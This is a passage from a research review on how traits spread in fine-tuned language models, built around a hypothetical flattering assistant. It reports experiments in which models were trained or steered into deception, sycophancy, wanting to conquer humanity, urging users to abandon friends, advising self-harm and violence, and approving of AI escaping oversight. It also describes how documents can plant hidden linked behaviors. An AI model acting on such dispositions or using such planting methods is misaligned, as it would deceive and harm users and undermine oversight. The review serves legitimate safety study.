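So the least typical habit, the tea, is the best evidence for Marlo, whereas typicality in the similarity-coverage model predicts that it is the worst habit to train. The predictions differ because the coverage calculation takes the category as given, while a model fine-tuned without any mention of Marlo first has to identify the category. A fair test of typicality would therefore also measure how distinctive each habit is.

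The order of information in the documents could also matter. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" does not become more likely to produce his name when a prompt asks for the mayor. Imran and colleagues' training data included some questions that gave the chatbot's name and others that asked which chatbot suits a user who wants replies in German. If every document about Marlo gives the name before the habits, the model may learn to associate the name with flattery without learning to produce the name when given a description of flattery.

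### Joining the two inferences

Berglund et al. and Imran et al. gave each chatbot only one behavior, so they could not test whether training on one behavior brings out another. Hahm et al. combine the two inferences by describing characters with two behaviors and fine-tuning on one of the two behaviors.

Models may have difficulty combining facts they learned separately unless they write out the steps. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about invented people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the separate facts and could say where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though the training data gave the combined answer for hundreds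 of other couples.

The same models succeeded when both facts appeared in one training document or when one fact came from pretraining. For example, a model that had learned Kevin's favorite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favorite language. If dispositions spread the same way, documents that describe flattery and the tea together should work much better than separate documents about each.

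However, the two inferences may be easier to make through fine-tuning than while answering a single question. During fine-tuning, the model can make the first inference gradually, over a thousand examples of flattery, so that only the second remains when a user asks about tea. Treutlein and colleagues similarly found that models inferred hidden facts better from fine-tuning than from up to 200 of the same examples in a prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) traces several such results to one fixed change in a model's internal activity, so the model may not need a distinct representation of Marlo's name.

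When an untrained behavior fails to appear, experimenters can check which inference failed. They can test the second inference by itself by asking the document-trained model to answer as Marlo. Asking the fine-tuned model which known character it most resembles tests the first, but only roughly, because post-training usually teaches an assistant to give its official name.

### How reliable the inferences are in newer models

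Most of these experiments used old models. Leading models in late 2026 are much better at combining facts without written reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra can often answer questions that chain four or more facts. But those facts are well known and come from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues' models failed only when both facts were new, as they are with Marlo.

Recent work suggests that models can absorb descriptions too readily. Evans and his co-authors report that models' trouble with negations extends to documents that flag a claim as false, so a disclaimer about the tea might not prevent the habit. Evidence about the source's reliability may work better than a disclaimer. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two fictional news outlets. Other training texts agreed with one outlet 75 percent of the time, and the model recalled that outlet's version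 for 92 percent of new chatbots. They tested only recall, though, and early attempts to extend the result to behavior were inconclusive.

The inference from behavior to character depends on whether the examples fit together. Evans also summarizes an experiment in which models trained both to care about users' health and to promote smoking did not settle into a stable persona. The training context matters too, according to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which links the persona that context brings out to how far a trained behavior spreads.

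Mukherjee and colleagues found much more regularity in a simpler case, the spread of one trait to new subjects. They fitted a line relating the rate of a trait in the trained subject to its rate in an untrained one, then used the line to predict results for a model they had left out. The median R², the share of variation that the predictions explained, was .94 for sycophancy and .67 for unsafe advice. So a model trained to flatter people about their essays will probably flatter them about other things to a fairly predictable degree. This result concerns a single behavior and does not depend on any described character, so it provides little evidence about whether a model will also adopt a different behavior that is only described in text.

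## Fine-tuning on one described behavior and testing another

Hahm and colleagues tested whether documents can connect two otherwise separate behaviors, as the documents about Marlo connect flattery with the tea. They invented three characters, each with one behavior that the model learns from fine-tuning and another that appears only in the documents.

| Character | Trained behavior | Untrained behavior |
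|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Names the owl as its favorite animal | Names the acacia as its favorite tree |
| Quanquer | Names quantum mechanics and quantum computing as its research interests | States that its goal is to conquer humanity |
| Ducky | Explains science in the voice of a friendly rubber duck | Urges users to give up a human friend and rely on it instead |

The two behaviors fit together better for some characters than for others. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. But the profiles give no reason why Acaciawl likes both owls and acacias, or why something that talks like a rubber duck would want people to drop their friends. The model that wrote the documents had instructions to present each pairing as real and established, and it wrote between 440,000 and 482,000 words about each character.

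Ducky is the closest of the three to Marlo. In the fine-tuning responses for Acaciawl, the speaker says its favorite animal is the owl, which is almost word for word what the documents say about Acaciawl. The Ducky responses instead demonstrate a way of talking, so the model has to recognize the behavior from examples, as it would with Marlo's flattery. Ducky's untrained behavior is also something the model does to a user, while for the other two characters the model only has to say something about itself.

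### Results in the four conditions

The experiment tested two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, under all four training conditions. Models given neither kind of training never showed any of the behaviors. Models trained only on the documents showed the untrained behavior 0 percent of the time and the behavior intended for fine-tuning at or near 0 percent. Fine-tuning without documents produced the trained behavior but not the untrained one.

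After both, the untrained behavior appeared for every character in both models, in 23 to 93 percent of responses (49 to 93 percent in Qwen). A model fine-tuned only to name quantum physics as its interest began saying it wanted to subjugate humanity, and one fine-tuned only to explain science like a rubber duck told users to let their friendships go.

This joint effect is about as clear as the design can produce, because the other three rates are all zero. It therefore equals the rate after both kinds of training, and converting the rates to another scale would not remove it. With 100 independent responses, however, an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. The document training did little harm to Qwen's general abilities. The model's scores on 500 mathematics problems did not fall, and its largest loss on a broad knowledge test was 2.2 percentage points.

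The effect appeared in all six combinations of model and character, so it is very unlikely to be a fluke, but its size is less certain. The error bars come from repeatedly sampling responses from the same trained model, so they don't measure how much the rates would vary between training runs. Any single rate could be off by a fair amount.

Hahm and colleagues also measured only the behaviors described in the documents. When the Quanquer model writes that it wants to conquer humanity, it may have learned only that goal or become villainous in general.

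### The reverse direction

In an appendix, Hahm and colleagues start from the same document-trained Qwen models and swap the two behaviors:

- After training on a preference for acacias, the model named the owl as its favorite animal in 100 percent of responses.
- After training on the goal of conquering humanity, it named the quantum fields in 97 percent.
- After training on discouraging friendships, it never used the rubber-duck voice, though it discouraged friendships in 100 percent of responses.

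The first two rates are higher than any that Qwen reached in the original direction, where the maximum was 93 percent. This would be expected if a distinctive behavior identifies its character better. Many people like owls, but few would name the acacia as their favorite tree, and an interest in quantum mechanics is much more common than a wish to subjugate humanity. Another possible explanation is that some behaviors are easier to elicit. The owl is an unsurprising answer to a question about favorite animals, and post-training gives an assistant no reason to avoid naming a field of physics.

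The failure with Ducky is harder to interpret. Hahm and colleagues suspect that the serious, fluent style of the advice in the training responses interfered, but they did not test this. The model may also have learned to act like the possessive chatbots familiar from fiction, which don't usually quack, instead of like Ducky.

Whatever the cause, Sloman's feature-based model would not have predicted this result. On this model, arguments from richly described cases to sparsely described ones are stronger than the reverse. The profile given to the document writer has five lines on Ducky's attitude to friendship and only one on its voice, so training on friendship should have brought out the voice more easily than the reverse. This isn't a clean test, since the competing style may have hidden any such effect.

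### Training on a near alternative

The four conditions leave open a less interesting explanation of the main result. Assistants often decline to name favorites. Fine-tuning on owls might have taught the model to state preferences freely, and after a thousand documents about acacias, the acacia could be the tree it is most likely to name. In that case, training on any favorite animal would have the same effect, and the pairing of owls with acacias would be irrelevant.

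Hahm and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the document-trained Qwen models on different answers to the same kinds of question. The fine-tuned models expressed each alternative behavior 100 percent of the time. The table gives the rate of the described character's untrained behavior, with the standard deviation across sampling seeds.

| Character | Alternative used in fine-tuning | Untrained behavior |
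|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers eagles | 9.0% ± 13.7 |
| Acaciawl | Prefers cats | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
| Quanquer | Is interested in chemistry | 10.0% ± 9.4 |
| Quanquer | Is interested in artificial intelligence | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
| Ducky | Explains science like Mickey Mouse | 4.0% ± 7.0 |
| Ducky | Explains science like a classroom teacher | 0.0% ± 0.0 |

All six rates are far below the 49 to 93 percent measured after training on the described behavior. The model trained on cats readily stated a favorite animal but never named the acacia.

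The standard deviations are large relative to the means mostly because each seed contributes only ten responses. With so few, chance alone would produce standard deviations of about 9, 9.5 and 6 points for eagles, chemistry and Mickey Mouse. Only the observed figure for eagles is clearly larger than that. It implies that the rate was 40 percent for one seed and zero for six of the others. Even that 40 percent is below the lowest average rate for the described behavior.

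The Acaciawl results have a more serious problem. The instructions for writing its documents included the claims that those who prefer an animal other than the owl also prefer a tree other than the acacia, and that anyone whose favorite animal isn't the owl has no specific preference for trees. So when the models trained on eagles and cats failed to name the acacia, they may have been following the documents. Nobody knows how much these claims mattered, especially as models don't always learn negations in their training data. But the experiment can't establish that a plain description of a character who likes owls and acacias would have an equally selective effect.

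Quanquer and Ducky had rates just as low, although their instructions contain no comparable claims about people with other interests or voices. These two characters are therefore the main evidence for selectivity.

A model that relied only on similarity would probably not behave like this. Owls and eagles are both birds of prey, and a preference for one resembles a preference for the other in almost every respect, yet changing the bird cut the rate from at least 49 percent to 9 percent. Similarity may still matter slightly, since eagles had some effect and cats had none, but one training run each is weak evidence for that.

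### Links that run through a shared behavior

Documents about different characters may have a behavior in common. Hahm and colleagues added 1,000 documents for each character that pair its untrained behavior with a third one, and left out the character's name:

- Those who love acacias have Gumi, a city in South Korea, as their favorite city.
- Those who seek to conquer humanity want someone to build a Dyson sphere (a vast structure that captures a star's energy) around Polaris.
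- An assistant that wants an exclusive relationship with its user recommends Johnnie Walker whisky as a birthday present for school classmates, because it expects the gift to cause conflict.

No document put the trained behavior and the third behavior together. A judge model checked all 8,098 documents, including the ordinary web text, except for one that its safety filter blocked, which the researchers read themselves.

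After training on the combined documents and then fine-tuning on owls, Qwen named Gumi as its favorite city in 100 percent of responses. The rate was 71 percent for the Dyson sphere after fine-tuning on quantum interests, and 64 percent for the whisky after fine-tuning on the rubber-duck voice. With only the documents or only the fine-tuning, all three rates were zero.

This is surprising because Balesni and colleagues' models could not combine two newly learned facts from separate documents without writing out the steps. Here, owls are linked to Gumi through acacias, across two sets of documents, and Qwen answered with its written reasoning switched off. Fine-tuning may have already made the connection from owls to acacias, leaving only the step from acacias to Gumi for when a user asks about cities.

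But the experiment lacks a control needed to make this convincing, in which Qwen reads only the documents that pair acacias with Gumi, and not those about Acaciawl, before training on owls. If Qwen still favored Gumi, the result would not be evidence of a chain from owls through acacias to Gumi. A model that has learned to name favorites might pick Gumi just because the documents so often call it a favorite city. Training on cats ruled out this kind of shortcut for acacias (with the reservation about the Acaciawl documents), but Hahm and colleagues report no such test for Gumi.

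If the chains are real, they would make side effects much harder to anticipate. Suppose a separate set of documents describes another assistant, which recommends the same tea as Marlo and also talks people out of seeing a doctor. A model fine-tuned on flattery might then discourage users from seeing a doctor. A developer who searched the documents for flattery would find Marlo, but nothing about doctors.

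### Bringing out the behavior without fine-tuning

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Hahm and colleagues wrote three for each character, such as "You are deeply fascinated by quantum mechanics and quantum computing", and none referred to the untrained behavior, even indirectly. They also tried activation steering, which Vennemeyer and colleagues used on praise and agreement. Hahm and colleagues added a vector to the model's internal activity that represented the behavior used in fine-tuning, such as a preference for owls.

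The table shows how often the untrained behavior appeared in the document-trained Qwen models, with no fine-tuning on behavior.

| Intervention | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, average of three wordings | 56% | 47% | 45% |
| System prompt, lowest and highest | 45–73% | 21–62% | 37–59% |
| Steering, best setting | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Steering, best setting after removing overlap | 70% | 80% | 60% |

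Neither the prompts nor steering had this effect on a Qwen model not trained on the documents. So fine-tuning is one of several ways to move a model toward a described character, and the link exists by the end of document training.

Prompting is by far the easiest way to look for such links. A developer who plans to fine-tune on flattery could first instruct the document-trained model to flatter people and see what else changes. Trying several wordings would be sensible, because the rate for Quanquer fell from 62 to 21 percent when the prompt used the wording "Your strongest interest is in" followed by the same two fields.

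However, two traits can be linked even when prompting doesn't reveal it. *engineering the generalisation landscape of llms* describes a way to link two traits without any documents. The author first trained a small set of added parameters that made a 3-billion-parameter model write in capital letters. The author then froze those parameters and trained the rest of the model to love owls when they were attached and to answer normally when they were removed. Afterwards, several ways of getting the model to write in capitals also brought out the love of owls, including new fine-tuning, steering and examples in the prompt. The only method that did not bring it out strongly was a system prompt asking for capitals. Links that come from documents may be easier to reveal by prompting, since a prompt can repeat the documents' own descriptions, but prompting may still miss some of them.

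The steering figures need more caution than the others because each is the best result from all 32 layers of the model and a range of strengths, with only ten responses per setting. They therefore overstate the effect of a typical setting. The untrained behavior appeared only within limited ranges. Still, picking the best setting cannot explain the whole effect, because no setting produced the behavior in the model without documents.

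Steering also allowed a check on whether the two behaviors simply overlap inside the model. If the vector for owls partly pointed toward acacias, adding it would bring out acacias for a trivial reason. Calling the vector for the steered behavior v and the one for the untrained behavior u, Hahm and colleagues removed the shared part:

v′ = v − (v · u / |u|²) u

The new vector v′ is at right angles to u, so adding it does not directly move the model's activity in the direction of u. The untrained behavior still appeared at similar rates. Either the model's later layers link owls to acacias on their own, or u was an incomplete measure of the preference for acacias.

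### Removing the untrained behavior

Hahm and colleagues could also prevent the untrained behavior from appearing. Between document training and fine-tuning, they applied negative preference optimization, a method that makes chosen responses less likely. It minimizes

loss = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)))

where p is the probability that the model gives to an unwanted response y to a prompt x, p₀ is the probability before this training began, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant (here 0.1). The loss falls as p drops below p₀, and the pressure to reduce p further fades as the gap grows.

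The unwanted responses came from 1,000 examples of the untrained behavior, and 50 updates were enough. Fine-tuning then produced the trained behavior at a rate of 98 to 100 percent, while the untrained behavior stayed at 0 percent for all three characters.

This probably made acacia answers unlikely, which would keep them from appearing even if the model still associated owls with acacias. To test whether the association survived, an experimenter could take a model that has also read the chained documents about Gumi, suppress its acacia answers, fine-tune it on owls and ask for its favorite city. If the model still named Gumi, the association would have survived.

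The method also requires a developer to know which behavior to suppress. With Marlo, someone would have to suspect the tea habit before it appeared and write a thousand examples of it. For this reason, Hahm and colleagues regard the result as a proof of principle.

### Characters who already resemble the assistant

In all three cases, documents alone did not change the model's behavior, perhaps because none of the characters is much like an ordinary assistant. Some of the writing instructions made this difference explicit, for instance by stating that general AI assistants have no sustained interest in quantum mechanics.

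*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes what can happen when the resemblance already exists. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, an open Chinese model, on 8,000 short stories about people giving advice. The adviser was helpful and polite in half of the stories and had a contrasting manner, such as being dismissive, in the rest. Each type of adviser had its own quirk. For example, when told not to do something, helpful advisers might start talking about bees, and dismissive ones about crows. A second version of the stories swapped the quirks, in case one was easier to learn.

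After training, the assistant adopted the helpful characters' quirk in about 50 percent of test conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10 percent. The training had no separate stage to make the assistant more helpful. Its existing helpfulness seems to have played the same role as fine-tuning Acaciawl on owls.

When the researchers used a system prompt to make the model dismissive, the model mostly showed the dismissive characters' quirk instead. In another version of the experiment, the contrasting character was sarcastic, ended replies in French and answered in lists. As the researchers added these features to the system prompt one at a time, the model tended to show that character's quirk more often and the ordinary helpful character's quirk less often.

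The two experiments are not directly comparable. In most of the *Story Imprinting* runs, the model learned to write the stories as replies to a user, and the stories show characters acting out their quirks, whereas much of the text about Acaciawl only describes it. A similar pattern did appear in a base model (one without post-training) trained on the stories as plain text. Together, the two experiments still suggest that Marlo, unlike Quanquer, is close to what the model already is, since Marlo is an assistant that helps people with their essays. The documents might therefore bring out some of the tea habit before any fine-tuning on flattery. If so, the documents-only condition would matter more than it did for Hahm and colleagues.

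### What pairs of behaviors can test

Viewed as a case of property induction, the main result is that text can connect behaviors with almost nothing in common. A preference for owls brought out a preference for acacias only with the documents. Similarity between the two preferences can't explain this difference, so the documents must have supplied something like a shared category.

People use categories in much the same way. *Inductive generalization with familiar categories* describes the common view that when adults have no perceptual information, they rely on an object's category, because members of a category are likely to share many properties. The documents gave the model a category called Acaciawl, with owls and acacias as its known preferences.

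The category also did not need a rationale, although Sloman's work on explanations suggested that one would help. Acaciawl's preferences have no common explanation, yet its untrained behavior had the highest average rate under system prompts. That behavior is also harmless, unlike the other two, so this comparison doesn't rule out that explanations help.

This design can't test for typicality effects. In the similarity-coverage model, a typical member of a category has a high average similarity to the category's members. If the similarity between owls and acacias is s, the average for each is (1 + s) / 2, so neither is more typical. The one-way result for Ducky therefore can't be a typicality effect in this sense.

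A proper test needs more behaviors and tighter control of similarity. The rocket-ship experiments in *Premise typicality as feature inference decision-making in perceptual categories* (Morgan and Johansen, 2021) are a good template because the test rocket was equally similar to the typical and atypical rockets. For Marlo, a developer would fine-tune one copy of the model on a central habit and another on a peripheral habit, then test both copies on a third habit equally similar to those two.

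Hahm and colleagues' experiment can't test for a diversity effect either, because diversity is a property of a set of premises and they trained only one behavior at a time. Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, gave people three premises per argument, either a varied set such as dogs, rats and whales or a similar set such as rabbits, raccoons and squirrels. They matched the sets for typicality, using ratings from 162 other people, so that a varied set would not make an argument stronger merely because its examples were more typical. A comparable experiment on a model, with two trained behaviors in each arm, would need at least four described behaviors, so Marlo's habits would be just enough.

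## How similarity limits the spread of a trained disposition

Hahm and colleagues had to write documents to connect owls with acacias. Most fine-tuning happens without such documents, yet dispositions still spread. The link between the trained behavior and the others must then come from pretraining, so nobody chose the category of linked behaviors or knows exactly what it contains. Experimenters can still measure where the disposition appears and whether it is limited to cases similar to the training examples.

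### Insecure code and old bird names

In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for the eradication of humanity. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behavior that follows fine-tuning on narrow bad examples.

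Insecure code and advice to commit violence share neither a topic nor a format. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* summarizes a common hypothesis that a model fine-tuned on insecure code generalizes from the malicious intent behind the code.

Harmless data can also cause this kind of spread. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on only 208 examples to give birds their 19th-century names began to act as if it were from that century on other topics too. An outdated bird name shares little except the period with most other things a writer of the time might have said. The books and letters of the 19th century seem to connect these otherwise unrelated behaviors, as the documents about Acaciawl did.

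An average over a few test questions doesn't show where a disposition spreads most, so both results give the impression that it can spread almost anywhere.

### Distance from the training prompts

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this by fine-tuning six open models on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They took 2,000 test prompts from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public chat with language models, and kept the 822 that a small model could answer harmfully when told to be evil. A judge model scored each fine-tuned model's responses from 0 (benign) to 100 (clearly evil).

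They measured how far each test prompt was from the training data in the following way:

1. Run the original model, before the harmful fine-tuning, on every training prompt. At the last token of each prompt, record the activity of one of the model's layers as a vector (a long list of numbers).
2. Average these vectors to get the center of the training prompts, c.
3. Record the same kind of vector, x, for each test prompt.
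4. Calculate distance = 1 − (x · c) / (|x| |c|), which is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens.

They then sorted the test prompts by distance from the training prompts, put them into groups of up to 20 and averaged the scores in each group. Closer groups tended to have higher scores in all 12 combinations, and the rank correlation between distance and score averaged −.73. The correlation was only −.07 in the original models, so the nearby prompts were not just ones that draw bad answers from any model.

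The correlation of −.73 is between groups of 20 prompts, and averaging within each group removes most of the variation unrelated to distance. If the effect of distance is linear and the remaining variation is independent from prompt to prompt, a correlation of −.7 between groups corresponds to only about −.2 between single prompts. Distance would then predict the general region a disposition reaches well, but its effect on any particular question poorly. The −.73 also comes from the best layer for each combination, though Li and colleagues found the pattern in many layers.

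The relationship also depends on how similarity is measured. With straight-line distance, it reversed for one model trained on insecure code (Gemma 3), because that distance mostly reflected the vectors' lengths.

The open-endedness of the test prompts is also a possible confound. A request for advice leaves much more room for a harmful answer than a request to translate a sentence into French. When a judge model rated the test prompts for open-endedness, the more open-ended ones were closer to the medical, financial and sports data. In the eight combinations that used those datasets, distance could therefore partly reflect how much freedom a prompt allows. The comparison with the original models doesn't rule this out, because open-endedness might make no difference until the model has a harmful disposition to express. For insecure code, open-endedness and distance were not strongly related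 in this way, yet distance still predicted the scores. The four combinations with insecure code are therefore the best evidence that distance itself matters.

Distance is a poor predictor of scores when only a question's wording changes. Li and colleagues took the eight questions from the original emergent-misalignment experiment and made 200 versions of each by adding random tokens to the end. The added tokens hardly affect a question's meaning, but scores for versions of the same question spanned 52 to 74 points on average, depending on the model. Distance had almost no correlation with these changes in score (−.06 to −.12), and it did little better with paraphrases.

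They had more success with a direction v, which they fitted to the 822 prompts by minimizing

(1/n) Σ ((xᵢ − c) · v − yᵢ)² + λ|v|²

where yᵢ is the fine-tuned model's score on prompt i, and the last term keeps v from growing too large. The position of a reworded question along v correlated with its score at .33 to .75. Two prompts can be equally far from the training data and still get very different answers, so it seems to matter in which direction a prompt differs as well as how much. But v is only available after someone has fine-tuned the model and scored its answers, whereas distance is available beforehand.

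### The format of the examples

If closeness to the training prompts matters, changing their form but not their content should change how far a disposition spreads. Li and colleagues tested this with several datasets, including one of unpopular tastes. In the original version, a user asks what kind of music the model likes, and the response is a sentence expressing a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the new version, the user asks for a function that returns the model's favorite kind of music, and the response is a function that returns the same sentence. They similarly rewrote the bad medical advice as code, and turned the insecure code into conversations in which a user asks for programming advice.

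The advice format, which is closer to the test questions, caused significantly more misalignment than the code format. Changing the format alone reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5 percent on average.

The rewriting sometimes changed the content. In one example, the original reply contains a faulty security check. The advice version includes the same check and adds that fixing it would be "unnecessary fussiness", which makes it more openly bad than the code it replaced. However, the results for medical advice and musical taste don't depend on this example, and they support the same conclusion.

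By this reasoning, training a model to flatter people in chats about their essays would lead to more flattery in other chats than training it to write the same compliments in the comment field of a grading program. The model trained on the comment field might seem unaffected if it were tested only in chats.

### Predicting the answers to single questions

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted scores for individual questions. They fine-tuned Qwen models on narrow datasets and sampled 50 or 100 responses to each question, so each score is much less noisy than one based on a single response. They measured how strongly the models' activity pointed along 150 randomly chosen directions while the models read only the question, before the narrow fine-tuning. They then predicted the scores from these measurements, using a type of regression that drops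 unhelpful predictors.

The regression explained between 20 and 50 percent of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fitting. Like the direction v, it needs scores from a fine-tuned model, so it can't be used to make predictions in advance. It does show that where the disposition appears depends in good part on how the model already represented the questions.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning changed the model's activity for each prompt. The more a test prompt overlapped with the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more closely the direction of its change tended to match theirs. This is roughly what we would expect if teaching the model to treat one set of prompts differently also changes how it treats similar prompts in the same way.

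The datasets also mattered. If the results had depended only on the original model, all the narrow datasets would have produced nearly the same scores on the same questions, but they did not.

### How much of a disposition reaches another subject

A developer often wants the reverse of this information: given that a model now shows a trait in 90 percent of answers about medicine, how often will it show the trait elsewhere? The line that Mukherjee and colleagues fitted answers this. It has the form

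Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to the probit scale. Suppose that a is −.5 and b is .6 (invented values). A model that gives unsafe advice in 50 percent of answers about medicine would then do so in 31 percent of answers about the new subject, and one with a rate of 90 percent would reach 61 percent.

Researchers trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on other subjects such as cooking, home repairs and cybersecurity. For sycophancy, they trained on medicine or law. They varied the learning rate over six orders of magnitude, along with the amount of data, the length of training and several other settings. For each pair of subjects, these changes mostly moved models along a single line relating behavior in the trained subject to behavior in the tested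 one. Two common ways of restraining fine-tuning, LoRA with few parameters and a penalty on large weights, left the slope nearly unchanged. Both reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by weakening what the model learned from the training subject.

Zhang and colleagues similarly found that, in most cases, the better a model fitted its narrow training data, the more misaligned it became in general. They tried several learning-rate schedules, and none fitted the data equally well while causing clearly less misalignment.

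Restricting which layers the training could change made more difference. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers at a time. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers produced lower slopes than training the first three in all ten pairs of subjects. When they matched models that gave unsafe advice at nearly the same rate in the trained subject, the median difference in other subjects was only 2 points. But among matched models with rates of at least 50 percent, those trained in the last layers had rates 28 points lower in other subjects. A developer could therefore limit the spread somewhat while keeping the trained behavior by training only the last layers, at least for this trait.

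Spread between two subjects isn't always equal in both directions. In OLMo 3, the slope was .82 from medicine to extreme sports but .16 from extreme sports to medicine. In the other models, the slope from sports to medicine ranged from .39 to .66. Similarity alone can't easily explain an asymmetry as large as OLMo 3's, because the similarity between two subjects is the same in both directions. Typicality could explain it, if health advice is a more typical kind of advice than skydiving tips. However, each subject had its own judging instructions, so part of the asymmetry may come from how strictly the judge scored each one.

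The absolute rates depend on how responses are judged. Of more than half a million responses about medicine and home repairs, 25 percent counted as unsafe under the judging instructions that Mukherjee and colleagues wrote, but only 4 percent counted as misaligned under those from the original emergent-misalignment study. The roughly straight lines appeared under both sets of instructions.

### Why sycophancy spreads more evenly

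The models were roughly as sycophantic about finance, security or sports as about the subject of their training. It made little difference which layers were trained. The researchers suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily, but they did not test any cause.

One possible cause is that the sycophancy training and test prompts were more alike. In the sycophancy examples, a user gives a name and a mistaken belief ("I'm David, and I believe that..."), whether the subject is insulin or a lawyer's letter. The training and test prompts also came from the same source, whereas for unsafe advice, the researchers took the training prompts from an earlier study and had a model write most of the test prompts. If a shared format makes prompts more similar, as the experiments with code suggest, sycophancy didn't have to generalize as far as unsafe advice did.

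The behaviors also differ in how much knowledge they require. A model can agree with a user's mistaken belief about investments by repeating it, but to give dangerous advice about canning vegetables, it has to know which practices are dangerous and recommend one. A behavior that works the same way in every subject may carry over more easily than one that needs new content for each.

When Mukherjee and colleagues applied the line to models they had left out of the fit, the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both sycophancy and unsafe advice. The line explained more of the variation in sycophancy, probably in part because some models' rates of unsafe advice hardly changed between training runs, which left little variation to explain. In 7 of the 50 tests with unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the left-out model's own average.

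### Similar prompts and similar behaviors

All these studies follow one disposition from one set of prompts to another. The question about Marlo is different, because it asks whether training on one behavior brings out another. The two kinds of similarity can vary separately:

| | Prompts similar to the training prompts | Prompts unlike the training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behavior | Flatters a user about a short story | Flatters a user about a tax return |
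| Untrained behavior | Recommends the tea to a user who wants to stay awake to finish an essay | Recommends the tea to a user who is planning a wedding |

Li and colleagues calculated distance from the training prompts, not the responses, so it contains no information about behavior. A dataset that pairs the same medical questions with good answers has exactly the same center. Distance can therefore help predict where a model's known disposition will appear, but not which disposition the model will acquire.

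Similarity to the training examples could affect how an experimenter tests for untrained behaviors. If the tea habit appears more readily in conversations that resemble those examples, an experimenter who asks only about weddings could miss it. Asking about drinks in both kinds of conversation would distinguish a habit that hasn't spread from one that has spread only to prompts similar to the training examples.

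Measuring similarity to the center of the training prompts also differs from the similarity-coverage model, which compares each case with the closest premise. The two measures should mostly agree for a narrow dataset. But if a dataset mixes essays with tax returns, its center may lie between them and be close to neither.

### Eight behaviors after thirteen kinds of training

Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behavior separately with their benchmark, EMERGE, which has 3,202 test items. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, one at a time. Six of the datasets contain incorrect answers about cars, careers, education, finance, law or science. The other seven contain insecure code, bad medical answers, wrong mathematics, biased opinions, openly evil answers, hallucinations (invented facts) and sycophantic answers.

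For each dataset, they removed test items on the same subjects as the training examples. They also trained control models, which in 12 of the 13 cases saw the same prompts with good answers. If r is the rate of a behavior before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

This is the share of the possible increase that took place. The table gives averages over all models and datasets. Its first column is the plain increase in the rate, averaged from their results for each model.

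| Behavior | Increase in percentage points | Shift | Shift in control models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-human sentiment | 23 | .23 | .00 |
| Abusive content | 21 | .21 | .00 |
| Discrimination | 21 | .24 | −.01 |
| Deception | 21 | .43 | −.11 |
| Hallucination | 19 | .25 | .03 |
| Dangerous content | 16 | .18 | −.02 |
| Sycophancy | 11 | .13 | .00 |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 5 | .04 | −.02 |

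Deception had by far the largest shift, ranking first for 9 of the 13 datasets, although in percentage points it rose no more than abusive content or discrimination did. The models already deceived in 40 to 70 percent of responses before fine-tuning, so there was less room for an increase and each percentage point counted for more.

The control models hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the increases, rather than fine-tuning on those subjects. One exception is a model that became noticeably worse after training on secure code, the only control whose prompts differed from those in the harmful dataset.

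A general tendency to be a bad assistant would explain these results better than a step-by-step spread from each behavior to the ones most similar to it. Most of the datasets teach a model to give wrong or harmful answers to factual and practical questions, and the closest of the eight behaviors is arguably hallucination. Anti-human sentiment, such as approving of AI systems that escape human oversight, has little to do with bad advice about cars, yet it increased slightly more than hallucination did. Sycophancy increased much less than either.

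The dataset of sycophantic answers is especially relevant to Marlo. Training on it increased untrained behaviors almost as much as sycophancy itself. The five untrained behaviors that Domingues and colleagues could still measure (deception, dangerous content, anti-human sentiment, abusive content and discrimination) shifted by .33 on average. Sycophancy shifted by .38 on average on subjects absent from the training data, though that figure is based on only 71 questions.

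Some of this may be sycophancy. In the items for anti-human sentiment, and in many of those for abusive content, the model has to agree or disagree with an objectionable statement. A model that has learned to agree with whatever it reads will endorse these statements even if it has no particular attitude to humanity. A test for the untrained behavior should use questions where the trained behavior wouldn't produce the same answer. In Marlo's case, that means not asking whether the user is right that this brand of tea is the best.

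### What a single score leaves out

Most earlier studies of emergent misalignment used the eight original questions and reported a single rate. Domingues and colleagues also gave these questions to all 104 fine-tuned models. The examples below are averages over the eight models.

| Training data | Misaligned answers to the eight questions | Shift on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 17% | .33 on average |
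| Hallucinations | 8% | .31 on average |
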